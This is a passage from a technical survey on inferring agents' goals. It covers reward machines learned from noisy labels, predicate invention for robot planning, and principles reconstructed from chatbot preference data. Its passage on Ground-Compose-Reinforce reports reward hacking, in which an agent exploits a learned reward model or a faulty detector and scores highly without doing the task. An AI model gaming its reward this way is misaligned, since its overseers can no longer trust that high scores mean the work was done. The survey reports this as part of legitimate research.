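The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent, but a trained network always gives the same output for the same image. Suppose instead that each cell has a 1% chance of being one that the detector always mislabels. A 100-step run that visits 20 distinct cells then has a correct trace with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. In the other 18% of cases, the error recurs every time the agent visits a mislabeled cell, so watching for longer doesn't remove it.

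### Revising the labels while learning

Verginis and colleagues let the learner correct its labels as it explores. For each cell and proposition, it stores a probability b that the proposition holds there. Let O_T be the probability that the sensor fires where the proposition is true, and O_F the probability that it fires where the proposition is false. By Bayes' rule, an alarm changes b to

b O_T / (b O_T + (1 − b) O_F)

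If the sensor detects nothing, 1 − O_T and 1 − O_F replace O_T and O_F. The cell gets the label whenever b is at least 0.5.

For example, let O_T = 0.8, O_F = 0.2 and b = 0.5 at the start. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 4, and each silence divides them by 4. If the first visit to row 1, column 4 produces a false alarm, b rises to 0.8 and the cell gets the wrong label. If the next nine visits produce one more alarm and eight silences, the odds fall to 1 to 4,096 and the cell loses that label.

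If the learner changed its labels after every observation, its stored episodes would be labeled inconsistently, so it keeps two sets of probabilities. One stays fixed while the learner looks for a machine that reproduces the rewards, as in the method of Xu and colleagues, and the other changes with every observation. When the two sets differ by more than a threshold, the learner adopts the newer one and starts again, discarding its machine, its stored episodes and what it has learned about how to act.

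The researchers tested this on 75 house floor plans, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. They used four kinds of sensor and, separately, random labels that never changed.

| | Labels revised | Labels fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plans on which it inferred a machine | 75 | 63 |
| Median training steps until the agent earned the reward | 40,100 to 48,900 | 189,900 |

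The second column overstates how well the fixed labels worked, because the researchers left out 12 floor plans on which the search for a machine took too long. On a harder task, learning with fixed labels never produced a machine.

Verginis and colleagues prove that the agent almost surely learns optimal behavior in the limit if its labels become correct after finitely many episodes and stay correct. Whether they do depends on how well the learner knows its sensor. In one experiment, the sensor always reported the opposite of the truth, yet the median learning time was 776,000 steps, the same as with a perfect sensor. The learner knew the sensor's correct values, O_T = 0 and O_F = 1, so it could invert the readings. If O_T and O_F are equal, readings never change b, so the learner can't improve its labels.

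### Tracking the machine's node

An agent that can't correct its labels can still allow for the fact that they may be wrong. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies agents that learn to perform a known task with an unreliable detector. In one example, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. At one of the pyrite cells, its detector gives a 60% probability of gold. Li and colleagues compare three ways for the robot to work out whether the reward machine is at the node for "has gold".

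The naive method treats a predicate as true whenever its probability is at least 50%. The robot then digs at the pyrite cell, concludes that it has gold, and carries the pyrite to the depot for no reward. The mistake also affects every later step, because the robot computes each node from the one before.

Another way is to keep a probability for each node and update it with each new label, as neural reward machines do. After one dig at the pyrite cell, "has gold" has a probability of 0.6. If the robot digs there again, the probability rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and after five digs it is 0.99. But the cell contains the same metal each time, so the probability should have stayed at 0.6. The error comes from treating five readings of one fact as five separate chances of finding gold, and it can happen even if 60% is the right probability for cells that look like this one.

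The third way is to train a model that predicts the node from the entire history. Such a model can learn that a second dig in the same place changes nothing. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, a good enough model of this kind gives the right probabilities even when part of the state is hidden. The other two ways are guaranteed to be right only if the agent observes the full state, in which case an ideal detector would make no errors.

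In tests that included camera-like images and hidden information, they report that using the task's structure despite uncertain labels sped up learning and increased total reward. The rewards during training came from the true labels. Parac and colleagues add that a model that predicts the node needs perfect labels during its training. Someone observing another person's agent has neither perfect labels nor knowledge of the machine.

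### Learning a machine from unreliable traces

Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, start without the machine. Their system, Prob-IRM, turns sensor readings into a machine as follows:

1. Convert every reading into a probability with Bayes' rule, as in the 65% example. A run becomes a list of probabilities.
2. Draw definite traces from this list by flipping a weighted coin for each proposition at each step.
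3. Turn the traces into examples for ILASP, the logic-learning system. If the run achieved the goal, the machine should end at its success node. If the run failed, it should end at its failure node, and if the run was unfinished, at neither.
4. Let ILASP find the machine with the lowest cost, which is the length of its rules plus a penalty for each example it gets wrong. A trace that comes up often has a larger penalty.
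5. Learn a new machine when the current one predicts the outcomes of runs too poorly.

The penalties in step 4 are the main difference between Prob-IRM and the method of Xu and colleagues, whose machine has to reproduce every stored episode. Suppose an agent delivers coffee and the coffee reading has a probability of 0.9. About one in ten of the sampled traces will then show the agent reaching the office without coffee. A learner that had to fit every trace would make the coffee optional, but Prob-IRM can accept a small penalty and keep the rule "coffee, then office".

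In the 2024 experiments, agents often did about as well with learned machines as with handcrafted ones when only the first item's sensor was noisy. The exceptions were the noisiest version of a task with coffee and mail and the two noisiest versions of the A, B, C, D patrol. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Parać and colleagues found that an alarm had to be correct about 75% of the time for the method to work reliably. When alarms were correct only half the time, the experiments didn't finish within 24 hours.

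The 2026 version from Parac and colleagues uses neural networks to choose actions and also works in a continuous environment with moving balls. Under noise, it generally did much better than an earlier method that treats every label as correct. But when alarms were correct 80% of the time, its performance began to fall once the agent had to visit four places in order, and fell sharply at five. The chance that a sampled trace contains every label the task requires drops from 0.8³ = 51% with three places to 0.8⁵ = 33% with five.

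A learner that tolerates errors can also mistake part of the goal for noise. Suppose the goal is to visit either A or B, and half the runs go to each. In an example from the 2026 paper, the penalties add up to 10, so ignoring all the runs to B incurs a penalty of 5, while a rule that covers them incurs 6. The machine with the lowest penalty therefore accepts only A. If later runs keep changing the balance, the learner can switch between A and B forever, though the researchers consider this unlikely in practice.

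A machine that works well with a noisy sensor may also differ from the true one. When all the sensors were noisy in the coffee task, agents with learned machines did better than agents with the correct handcrafted machine. False alarms slowly raised the probability that the correct machine had reached its last node, which ended runs too early. The learned machine was less sensitive to false alarms. That helps an agent act, but the learned machine partly describes the sensor, so an observer who took it as a description of the task alone would be wrong.

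Most of these experiments used simulated sensors with known error rates, but one used linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for the mail room. Agents with learned machines did only slightly worse than agents with the handcrafted machine, but neither group learned optimal behavior.

Prob-IRM always receives the correct outcome of each run, for instance from a person who judges it. The learner can therefore compare its noisy traces with reliable information, which an observer of somebody else's agent lacks.

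### Learning detectors from labeled trajectories

The methods so far take the detector as given. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, a 2025 paper by Li, Klassen and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind the mining example, shows how to train one. A neural network learns to predict labels from trajectories in which every state is correctly labeled. A person then writes a reward machine over the same symbols. The agent runs the machine on the network's labels to compute its own rewards, and learns from them by trial and error.

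This needs relatively little data because the network learns only the symbols, while the structure of the task comes from the machine. One test environment is a gridworld with five symbols: red, green, blue, triangle and circle. Once the network recognizes these, a person can specify "a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", or any other task using these symbols, without collecting new labels.

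The other environment is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Random movements almost never lift a box, so the agent would rarely earn a reward. The system therefore also learns how close each state is to making each proposition true, and how close to making it false. For "p and q" it uses the lower of the values for p and q, and for "p or q" it uses the higher.

The gridworld required 5,000 labeled trajectories of random movement. For the robot, the researchers steered the arm by hand through 350 trajectories, each involving at most one box. They ran the training five times for each task.

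| Robot task | Average result | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the red, blue and green boxes in turn | 1.00 | 1 |
| Find the green box, which may be in a closed drawer, and lift it | 0.61 | 1 |

The first result is impressive because no labeled trajectory shows anyone handling two boxes. Without the measure of closeness, the agent scored 0 on both tasks. An agent trained with a network that had learned to predict whole-task rewards from the same data also scored 0 on both. It earned high rewards from the network but almost none under the true labels, a failure known as reward hacking.

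Reward hacking can also happen with detectors for single symbols. If a detector wrongly outputs "box lifted" when the arm is in an odd position, training will steer the agent towards that position, because it earns the same reward there as for lifting the box. An error that affects 1% of states can then affect most of the agent's steps. Li and colleagues concede that a reward machine is unambiguous only if its propositions are, and that their ambiguity "remains a concern".

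The system also needs more than the 350 trajectories themselves, because they have to be labeled. The researchers labeled them with a handcrafted labeling function, so in these experiments somebody had already written the rules that the network was supposed to learn. They suggest that people could label the trajectories instead. An observer could apply a network trained this way to another agent's behavior, but would have to choose the symbols in advance, and the agent might visit states unlike any in the labeled set.

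### Errors that repeat

Each remedy works only for errors of a certain kind.

| Remedy | What the designers supply | What the errors have to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Revising labels (Verginis and colleagues) | rewards and the sensor's error rates | they occur at the stated rates |
| Updating node probabilities label by label | the machine and a probabilistic detector | each reading is independent |
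| Predicting the node from the history (Li and colleagues) | the machine, and true labels during training | they follow the same patterns as in training |
| Learning from weighted traces (Parać and colleagues) | the outcome of each run and the sensor's error rates | they are independent, and rare enough for correct traces to dominate |
| Training detectors (Li and colleagues) | labeled trajectories | they are rare in the states the agent visits |

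Random errors fit these assumptions fairly well, but consistent errors can make the learner more confident in a wrong answer with each visit. Suppose a shadow at row 1, column 4 makes the sensor report an obstacle on nine visits out of ten, while the learner still assumes a false-alarm rate of 20%. With the same numbers as before, ten visits produce odds of 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, in favor of an obstacle that doesn't exist, and further visits raise the odds. In all their experiments, Verginis and colleagues simulated readings that matched the learner's assumptions, and they left sensors that don't match them to future work.

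The hardest case is a detector that reliably tracks the wrong property. Suppose someone trains a coin detector on CoinRun's training levels, where the coin is always beside the end wall. The network may learn to recognize the wall instead, and it can still be right on every test image from the same levels. This mistake resembles the reasoning shortcuts in networks that learn from rewards, except that here every training example has the correct label. A vision model pretrained on varied images may be less likely to make it.

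An observer then uses the detector on levels with moved coins and watches the agent that always runs right. The detector reports a coin whenever the agent reaches the wall, so *eventually coin* fits every run that gets there, and the observer concludes that the agent seeks coins. Adjusting for random errors doesn't help, because the labels are consistent from run to run. One clue outside the labels is that these levels continue after the detector has reported a coin, even though collecting the coin ends a level.

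## Inventing predicates from images for robot planning

In most of the cases so far, a person had to think of a predicate, such as one about the coin, before any method could consider it. A program that proposes predicates might remove this requirement. Robotics researchers have built such programs, although they use them for planning rather than goal inference. A household robot may know how to pick things up, put them down and wipe a table, but still need to work out the order. A planner can find the order if it has predicates that describe when each skill works and what it changes. Engineers have usually written these predicates by hand, but in predicate invention a program adds ones that nobody supplied.

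The predicates describe objects. *OnTable(toy)* becomes an atomic proposition once someone fills in a particular toy. An operator describes a skill in these terms. For "pick up a toy from the table", it might be:

- preconditions: *HandEmpty*, *OnTable(toy)*
- becomes true: *Holding(toy)*
- becomes false: *HandEmpty*, *OnTable(toy)*

This format comes from STRIPS, a 1971 planning system. The planner starts from the propositions that are true now and searches for a sequence of operators that makes the goal true. Without *HandEmpty*, the plan might have the robot pick up a second toy while its gripper still holds the first.

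### Symbols from skills and from plans

In *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), George Konidaris and colleagues derived symbols from the conditions and effects of a robot's skills. In *STRIPS-WM* (2026), Ajith and Chamzas adopt the same perspective, treating two situations as the same if the same skills work in both, lead to equivalent results and satisfy the same goals. If a robot can wipe only clear tables, its planner has to distinguish them from cluttered ones but can ignore the color of the walls.

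In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2023), Tom Silver and colleagues present a program that generates many candidate predicates from a grammar and selects among them by hill climbing. The program tries adding each candidate to the current set, learns operators from the demonstrations, and keeps the candidate with the best score. It repeats this until no addition helps. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as measuring both whether planning with the learned operators reproduces the demonstrated plans and how few partial plans the planner has to examine.

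Suppose that in every demonstration, a person puts all the toys in a box and then wipes the table. If the goal is a clean table and the vocabulary has no predicate for toys on the table, the shortest plan is to wipe the table without moving the toys, which doesn't match the demonstrations. Adding "no toy is on the table" as a precondition for wiping puts the missing step back in the plan, so the score improves. Adding "the toy is red" doesn't change the plan, so the search leaves it out.

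### A vision-language model as proposer and detector

The 2023 method needed a noise-free list of every object's features. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, work from camera images instead, with a vision-language model. Their system, pix2pred, learned to clear and wipe a table from six demonstrations and to operate a juicer from ten, all recorded from a person's point of view. It works in three steps:

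1. The model looks at the images from a whole demonstration, along with the names of the skills and objects, and lists every proposition that might matter. The prompt also asks for synonyms and antonyms. For a burger-making game, the list includes *cooked(patty1)*, *grilled(patty1)* and *uncooked(patty1)*. The program then replaces the particular objects with variables.
2. The model labels each proposition as true, false or unknown in each image. Unknown counts as false.
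3. Hill climbing with a planning score selects a small set.

The model proposed more than 100 predicates in most of the test environments. Some were synonyms, which are useful because the search can keep whichever wording the model labels most reliably. To tolerate wrong labels, the program accepts a precondition if it held in about 80% of the cases where a skill had the same effects, and drops operators that cover less than 5% of a skill's uses.

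When labeling an image, the model first states what changes it expects from the skill, then what changes it sees, and then gives the labels. Athalye and colleagues found that this reasoning made the labels much more accurate. However, it could also lead the model to base a label on the skill's name. After "Cook", for example, the model might label the patty as cooked whatever the image shows. Someone who watches an agent press game buttons would not have such informative names.

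The researchers tested pix2pred on tasks for a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, with three starting states for each kind of test. They compared it with a method that gives a vision-language model the same demonstrations and asks it for a plan directly. The table shows how often each method produced a correct plan.

| Test | pix2pred | Planning directly |
|---|---|---|
| Table, with new objects, more objects or a new setting | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
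| Table, with new goals | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Juicer, with new objects, more objects or a new setting | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Juicer, with new goals | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The samples are small, but the simulated tests suggest why invented predicates help. In about half of the burger tests, the robot started with something in its hand, which never happened in training. The direct-planning model still had the robot pick up another item. Pix2pred had invented *HandEmpty*, so its planner had the robot put the first item down.

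Without selection, the system failed completely, because operators learned from the whole list fitted only the demonstrations. Letting the vision-language model choose the predicates worked less well than hill climbing. In the burger game, the model kept useful predicates such as *Cooked*, but also redundant or inconsistently labeled ones such as *Raw* and *Available*.

All the failures in the real-world tests came from wrong labels at test time. A different failure occurs when the model never proposes a predicate that the task needs, since selection can only discard candidates. The system can therefore express only what the proposed predicates allow, even though a person no longer has to write them.

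### Detectors trained on what skills change

Wang and colleagues give the language model a smaller role in their system, UniPred. The language model proposes which skills make a predicate true or false, and a neural network learns from demonstrations to detect the predicate. Each proposal is a list with one number per skill: 1 if the skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it has no effect. For *HandEmpty*, picking gets −1, placing gets 1 and pushing a box gets 0.

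These numbers replace labels for the images. If t is 1 or −1, the network's outputs before and after the skill should be

(1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2

so picking requires 1 before and 0 after, and placing the reverse. If t is 0, the two outputs should be equal, whatever they are.

A wrong proposal leads to contradictory labels. Suppose the language model proposes that picking and placing both make the hand empty. The situation after a pick is often the situation before a place, so the network has to output 1 for it as the result of the pick and 0 for it as the start of the place. If both cases are equally common, its best output is 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The system typically accepts a predicate only if the loss is below 0.005. Otherwise, the language model receives a score based on the loss and proposes new effects.

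This training can't teach the network what "red" means. No skill changes a toy's color, so every t is 0, and a network that always outputs "false" satisfies all the conditions. The designers have to supply predicates like this one, whose values never change. The training also can't distinguish two properties that always change together, which is the same difficulty as a reasoning shortcut.

For camera images, a program cuts out each object. A pretrained vision network, DINOv3, turns the cutout into a list of features, and a small classifier learns from those features. In the real-robot experiments, 20 demonstrations per task were enough.

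Selection again uses hill climbing and a planning score, but Wang and colleagues had to change how the planner handles conditions such as "no toy is on the table". STRIPS assumes that a skill always has the same effects. Picking up a toy makes this condition true only if no other toys are on the table, so the condition can't be a fixed effect of picking. UniPred instead calculates it from the individual *OnTable* propositions after each step of a plan. In a simulated table-cleaning task, this change raised the success rate on new tasks from 0% to 93.4%.

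Wang and colleagues also tested both systems on photographs of real scenes. The table gives the share of new tasks for which each found a workable plan.

| System | Cleaning a table | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| pix2pred | no usable model | no usable model |
| pix2pred with the correct predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| pix2pred with the correct predicates and some correct labels | 73.3% | 87.3% |

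Pix2pred failed to propose *HandEmpty* here. Supplying it and the other correct predicates solved only part of the problem, because detecting predicates in the scenes was the larger obstacle. The comparison favors UniPred in one respect, since its classifiers were trained on these scenes and pix2pred's vision-language model, GPT-4o, was not. Current models might label the scenes better than GPT-4o did.

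The language model's first guesses, used without revision, gave a success rate of 25.0% on new tasks across four simulated environments, compared with 94.2% for the full system. In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the names of the skills and known predicates from the prompt. Success fell only from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took more than three times as long. The names evidently speed up the search, while the demonstrations determine which predicates are kept. This is encouraging for an observer whose agent has no named skills, though Wang and colleagues still told the system which skill was in use at each step.

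### Predicates as code

A robot also has to plan for changes that it doesn't make directly, such as a jug filling under a running faucet. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns predicates together with rules for such processes, including how long they take. A language model proposes concepts from a recorded run and writes each one as a short Python function that returns true or false. In effect, the language model writes the labeling function, and a reward machine could use its output directly.

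The prompt names the predicate the robot must make true. The researchers tested the system in five simulated environments and listed the predicates a hand-written solution would need beyond those supplied at the start.

| Environment | Goal predicate supplied | Predicates left to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | *CupFilled* | *JugFilled* |
| Grow | *Grown* | *SameColor* |
| Boil | *HumanHappy* | *WaterBoiled*, *JugFilled*, *NoWaterSpilled*, and one about the jug and the faucet |
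| Domino | *Toppled* | *NotHeavy* |
| Fan | *BallAtLoc* | *FanFacingSide*, *OppositeFan* |

The predicates include *SameColor* because a plant grows only if the watering jug is the same color as its pot. Color doesn't affect what happens when a robot packs toys, so a planner doesn't need it for that task.

The task is to fill jugs and boil the water without spilling any. The name *HumanHappy* doesn't mention water, so it resembles the proposition *success* from the CoinRun section, and the system has to discover that these conditions matter. It comes closest of these systems to discovering the content of a goal, but unlike an observer of somebody else's agent, it can detect when the goal has been reached.

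The paper's main text describes a Bayesian score for selecting predicates. The score is the probability of the recorded changes, given the learned rules, multiplied by priors that favor fewer predicates and simpler rules. An appendix instead describes a planning score like Silver's. With either score, the search is greedy and starts from an empty set.

The system solved nearly all new tasks with more objects or harder goals in Coffee, Domino and Fan, and over 80% in Boil and Grow. With only the initial predicates and rules, the success rate was close to zero. The system also performed worse when the language model chose the rules without the Bayesian score, or when a simple heuristic replaced the language model's suggestions for the conditions of each rule. Without those suggestions, there could be up to 2⁵⁰ possible conditions for a single rule.

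One failure in Boil may have occurred because the prompt limited the vocabulary. Water spills if the faucet is on and there is either no jug under it or a full one, but the system learned only the case with no jug. Its algorithm allows one rule per effect, so it needs a single predicate that covers both cases, as the hand-written solution has. But the prompt includes an instruction to avoid predicates that combine others with "and" or "or".

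The prompt also forbids predicates based on position, distance or alignment. That may keep the search manageable in these environments, but it would exclude the cheese's distance, which helped predict where the maze-solving network would go.

### Predicates without names

Ajith and Chamzas's system, STRIPS-WM, receives only an image, the number of the action taken, and the image that followed. It uses no language model, object names or descriptions of skills. One network learns to give images the same code if they are interchangeable for planning. Each code becomes a point in a graph, and each recorded action becomes an arrow between two points.

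A constraint solver then assigns m bits (b0, b1, b2 and so on) to each point, and preconditions and effects on those bits to each action. Every recorded action must be possible where it occurred, and its effects should produce the bits of the next point. Among the solutions that fit best, the solver chooses one whose actions change few bits. Finally, a second network learns to predict the bits from images.

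The solver also needs evidence about what the robot can't do. It treats an action as impossible wherever the data don't show its use, with a penalty for each exception. Without this assumption, the model learned in a simulated dinner-table environment with 101 situations and 70 actions had only two distinct situations, and the success rate fell to 0%. The model still reproduced every recorded change, but it also allowed 6,864 unrecorded uses of actions, compared with nine in the full system. Forcing it to distinguish 101 situations didn't help much.

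An observer of a purposeful agent couldn't safely make the same assumption. Ajith and Chamzas tried to cover many situations when they collected their data. If a robot never picks up blue toys because it doesn't want them, the solver would infer that blue toys can't be picked up, and the model of the world would include the robot's preference as a precondition.

To test the system, the researchers gave it a starting image and a goal image and checked whether its plan led from one to the other. It succeeded every time with three blocks and with photographs of a real dinner table. In the simulated dinner-table environment, its success rate fell as the required plans got longer.

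The learned bits may not correspond to human concepts, even when planning works perfectly. In the blocks environment, three identical blocks can form three stacks in ten ways, and in six more arrangements the robot holds one block. The system distinguished all 16 situations with nine bits, but no single bit represents *HandEmpty*. Such a bit would have to change with every pick, because every pick fills the hand. In the published model, three of the nine pick actions change only one bit each, and each changes a different bit. The bits together still determine whether the hand is empty, because each situation has a different combination of values, but it takes several bits to express this.

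The preference for few changes helps explain this, since a *HandEmpty* bit would add a change to all 18 actions. As with *end* and *same* in CoinRun, the choice of basic predicates also affects which goals look simple. For example, "Keep the hand empty" is short in English but not when written in these bits. Ajith and Chamzas state that their mathematical guarantees cover only the fit to the recorded graph, not whether the system has recovered the true abstraction.

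### New names for old distinctions

Some invented predicates are combinations of ones that a person supplied. Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, use rule templates to build them. One template is

P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Z), R(Z, Y)

which defines a new relation P between X and Y through some intermediate Z. In a game where the agent has to cross a field with lava, the program invented a predicate for moving and reused it in its rules for movement and for death. It reached the goal in its second episode, while a standard reinforcement learning method first did so in episode 129.

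Composed predicates make rules shorter, and the program can reuse them on larger grids. But any rule that uses a composed predicate could be written at greater length with the predicate's definition instead. Someone still has to encode the basic predicates, including which cells contain lava, and Crespo-Fernández and colleagues leave learning these to future work. In contrast, a detector for "the juicer is open" adds a distinction that the supplied predicates may not be able to express.

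### What the planners start with

None of the four image-based or pretrained-model systems has to infer the goal, and most receive considerable help with perception.

| System | How it receives the goal | What it knows about actions and objects | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | predicates chosen by a person | named skills and described objects | images; in some simulations, also object features |
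| Wang and colleagues | predicates chosen by a person | named skills, object types and all unchanging predicates | images, point clouds or positions, depending on the task |
| Liang and colleagues | a predicate named in the prompt | models of its own skills and some basic predicates | object features that suffice for any relevant predicate |
| Ajith and Chamzas | an image of the desired situation | numbered actions | images |

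Liang and colleagues state that they simplify perception, so their experiments test whether a program can find useful concepts and rules but provide little evidence about whether it can recognize those concepts in a camera image.

STRIPS-WM takes a goal image instead of a goal predicate, but an image specifies a complete situation. A goal such as "put the mug anywhere except on the shelf" would need many images, or a predicate that expresses what those images have in common.

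### Selecting predicates that explain an agent

A planning score measures how useful a predicate is to someone who already knows the goal. Wang and colleagues remark that a toy's exact color is irrelevant when a robot has to clear a table. But if an observer watches a robot that packs only the red toys, the observer needs a color predicate to describe its goal. The planning score would discard that predicate because the robot's gripper handles red and blue toys equally well, so none of the operators needs it.

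Selecting predicates for planning can also pick out ones that the agent ignores. Touching the coin in CoinRun ends the level, so a planner must include *coin* to predict what will happen next, whether the agent seeks coins or just runs to the right. We therefore can't infer the agent's goal from the selection of *coin*.

To infer goals, the observer would have to score a vocabulary V by how well goals written in it explain the agent's choices. One possible score for observed behavior D is

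max over goals φ in V of [ log P(D | φ) + log P(φ) ] + log P(V)

P(D | φ) is the probability that an agent with goal φ would behave as observed, and the other two terms favor simple goals and small vocabularies. This score resembles the Bayesian score of Liang and colleagues, which instead favors predicates that explain how the world changes.

For example, suppose that a robot packs the three red toys out of six and stops. Under the goal "pack three toys", all 20 possible sets of three are equally likely, so the observed choice has a probability of 1/20. Under "pack the red toys", its probability is close to 1. If the prior penalizes the additional predicate by a factor of 100, the odds after one run are still 5 to 1 against "red". A second run of the same kind with new toys shifts the odds by another factor of 20, to 4 to 1 in favor.

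A long list of candidates requires some penalty. If a vision-language model proposes 100 unrelated properties, each true of three of the six toys, about five will match the robot's first choice by chance, and on average 0.25 will match both choices. Synonyms would all match the same choices, so more runs wouldn't separate them.

The observer would still need the predicates selected by their planning scores. A robot may leave a red toy behind because it cannot reach the toy, and P(D | φ) is accurate only if the world model includes what the robot can reach. So the observer needs one set of predicates for what the agent can do and another for what it is trying to do, and the two sets may overlap only partly.

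Computing the new score would also take longer, because an observer would have to predict behavior under every candidate goal, while the existing systems plan for goals they already know. Athalye and colleagues report that scoring a single set of predicates can already take many seconds. The observer would also need the systems to propose and learn different predicates. Pix2pred could propose "red", because it prompts for properties that stay the same throughout a demonstration, but UniPred could not train a detector for it.

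Pretrained vision-language models can nevertheless suggest predicates that the observer hadn't thought of, which the earlier methods couldn't do. Given a CoinRun screenshot, such a model would very probably list the coin. It is less likely to list a visual feature that affects a trained network but has no ordinary name. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human prior knowledge constrains the predicates their system can discover. STRIPS-WM doesn't depend on human words, but it is designed to give two images the same code whenever the difference between them doesn't matter for planning. Before the search for predicates begins, it may therefore discard a difference that the agent's goal depends on.

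## Predicates written in plain language for language models

A chatbot's behavior is text, so a predicate about it can be an ordinary sentence, such as "the answer flatters the user". A second language model can act as the labeling function by reading an answer and judging whether the sentence is true of it. Anyone can add a predicate to the vocabulary by writing another sentence.

Most methods for discovering such predicates start from preference data. Each item consists of a prompt, two responses A and B, and a record of which response a person or program preferred. Companies train chatbots on these choices, often by first training a reward model, a network that scores responses. A predicate that explains the choices may therefore describe a goal of a chatbot trained on them.

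### Compressing choices into principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct the choices. They call the list a constitution, after a training method in which a model gives feedback according to principles that people wrote. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Show a language model one pair of responses and the choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat for the other pairs.
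2. Convert each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and group similar principles.
3. Keep one principle from each group, at random.
4. Ask a language model which response each principle favors in every pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant there.
5. Discard principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. Rank the rest by right answers minus wrong ones, and keep the best few.

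The model sees the choice before it proposes a principle, so almost any principle it proposes will fit the pair it came from. Steps 4 and 5 check the principle against the other pairs. With 65 pairs, a principle that is right on 26 and wrong on 14 scores 12, the same as one that is right on 12 and irrelevant to the rest, so a weak general tendency can rank as high as a strict narrow rule.

Findeis and colleagues first planted rules and tried to recover them. In one set of 30 pairs, the choices favored cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The constitutions often closely matched the planted rules. This was an easy test, since the researchers had written ten pairs to illustrate each rule.

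Human choices are harder to use as a test because language models already tend to agree with them without a constitution. The researchers therefore reversed every majority choice in AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. GPT-4o wrote principles from half of the sampled pairs and applied them to the other half. The table shows how often its answers matched the reversed choices.

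| Pairs in each half | GPT-4o without principles | GPT-4o with principles |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27% | 66% |
| 324 | 34% | 61% |

The principles clearly carry information about the choices, although more than a third of the answers are still wrong. Without principles, the judge matches 27% of the reversed choices, which means it agrees with 73% of people's original choices. In the larger test, it agrees with 66% of them.

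GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the principles were of little use without a judge that could follow them. Without steps 4 and 5, the method also failed to beat chance on reversed choices.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a principle may match the choices without being anyone's reason for them, and that several constitutions may fit them equally well. One principle they tested was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched about 57% of the relevant choices in two large datasets, but people who chose the longer response probably did not want excess length.

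### From principles to a decision

A constitution doesn't specify how its principles combine. Suppose response A is more truthful, while B is more concise and more polite. Choosing by a majority of the three principles would select B, but a rule that puts truth first would select A. A temporal formula would specify how to combine them with "and" and "or", whereas a constitution leaves this to the judge, and nobody can inspect how the judge does it.

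In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on this step, using three datasets and six language models. They kept the principles fixed and compared a language model's decisions with a simple majority vote. The two agreed on 73.4% of new pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The language model matched people's choices 64.5% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 60.7% of the time. But Clifford and colleagues argue that some of the language model's accuracy comes from its own preferences rather than from the principles.

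They then refined the principles by discarding weak ones early and having a model rewrite mediocre ones based on where they had succeeded and failed. This raised the majority vote to 64.6% and the language model to 65.5%, so the majority vote, which anyone can check, did nearly as well as the opaque language model.

The form of the rule also affects which explanations look simple, as the choice of basic propositions did in CoinRun. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to compute the majority of an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, it needs at least 16,384 leaves, while a fixed order of priority needs only 59. A method that prefers small trees will therefore tend to infer a fixed order of priority even if people weigh all the principles together.

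The labels are also unstable. Two different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether one of the original principles applied to a pair. When both judged that it applied, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which response it favored. When a single model was run twice, its answers to these two questions matched 87.0% and 80.5% of the time. Refining the principles made no significant difference. So the same English sentence is a somewhat different predicate for each model. Simple predicates should be easier to judge consistently. The strongest current models may also do better, since the six models included several small ones.

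### Features first, names afterwards

A language model that explains one pair at a time may miss a pattern visible only across thousands of pairs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to find the patterns and a language model only to name them. On synthetic data with known answers, this method recovered the answers with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than the alternatives. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to seven preference datasets.

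Let e_A and e_B be the embeddings of the two responses, each a list of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns the difference e_A − e_B into a list z of 32 features and then tries to reconstruct the difference from z. On average only about four of the 32 may be nonzero, which pushes the network to reserve each feature for a kind of difference that recurs, such as one response using emojis and the other not. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value that B does. (Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to split up a language model's internal activity, but this one sees only embeddings of the text.)

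A language model then looks at five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. To test the description, another model uses it to label 300 new pairs, assigning 1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values.

Fidelity averaged 0.33, a correlation that accounts for only about 11% of a feature's variation. The researchers call the descriptions incomplete and advise users to look at the examples as well. They kept a feature if its fidelity was statistically significant, which takes a correlation of only about 0.18 with 300 pairs and 32 features. On average, about 12 of the 32 features failed this test and were dropped. A real pattern that people have no words for would probably fail too, so the language model's concepts still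 limit what the method can report.

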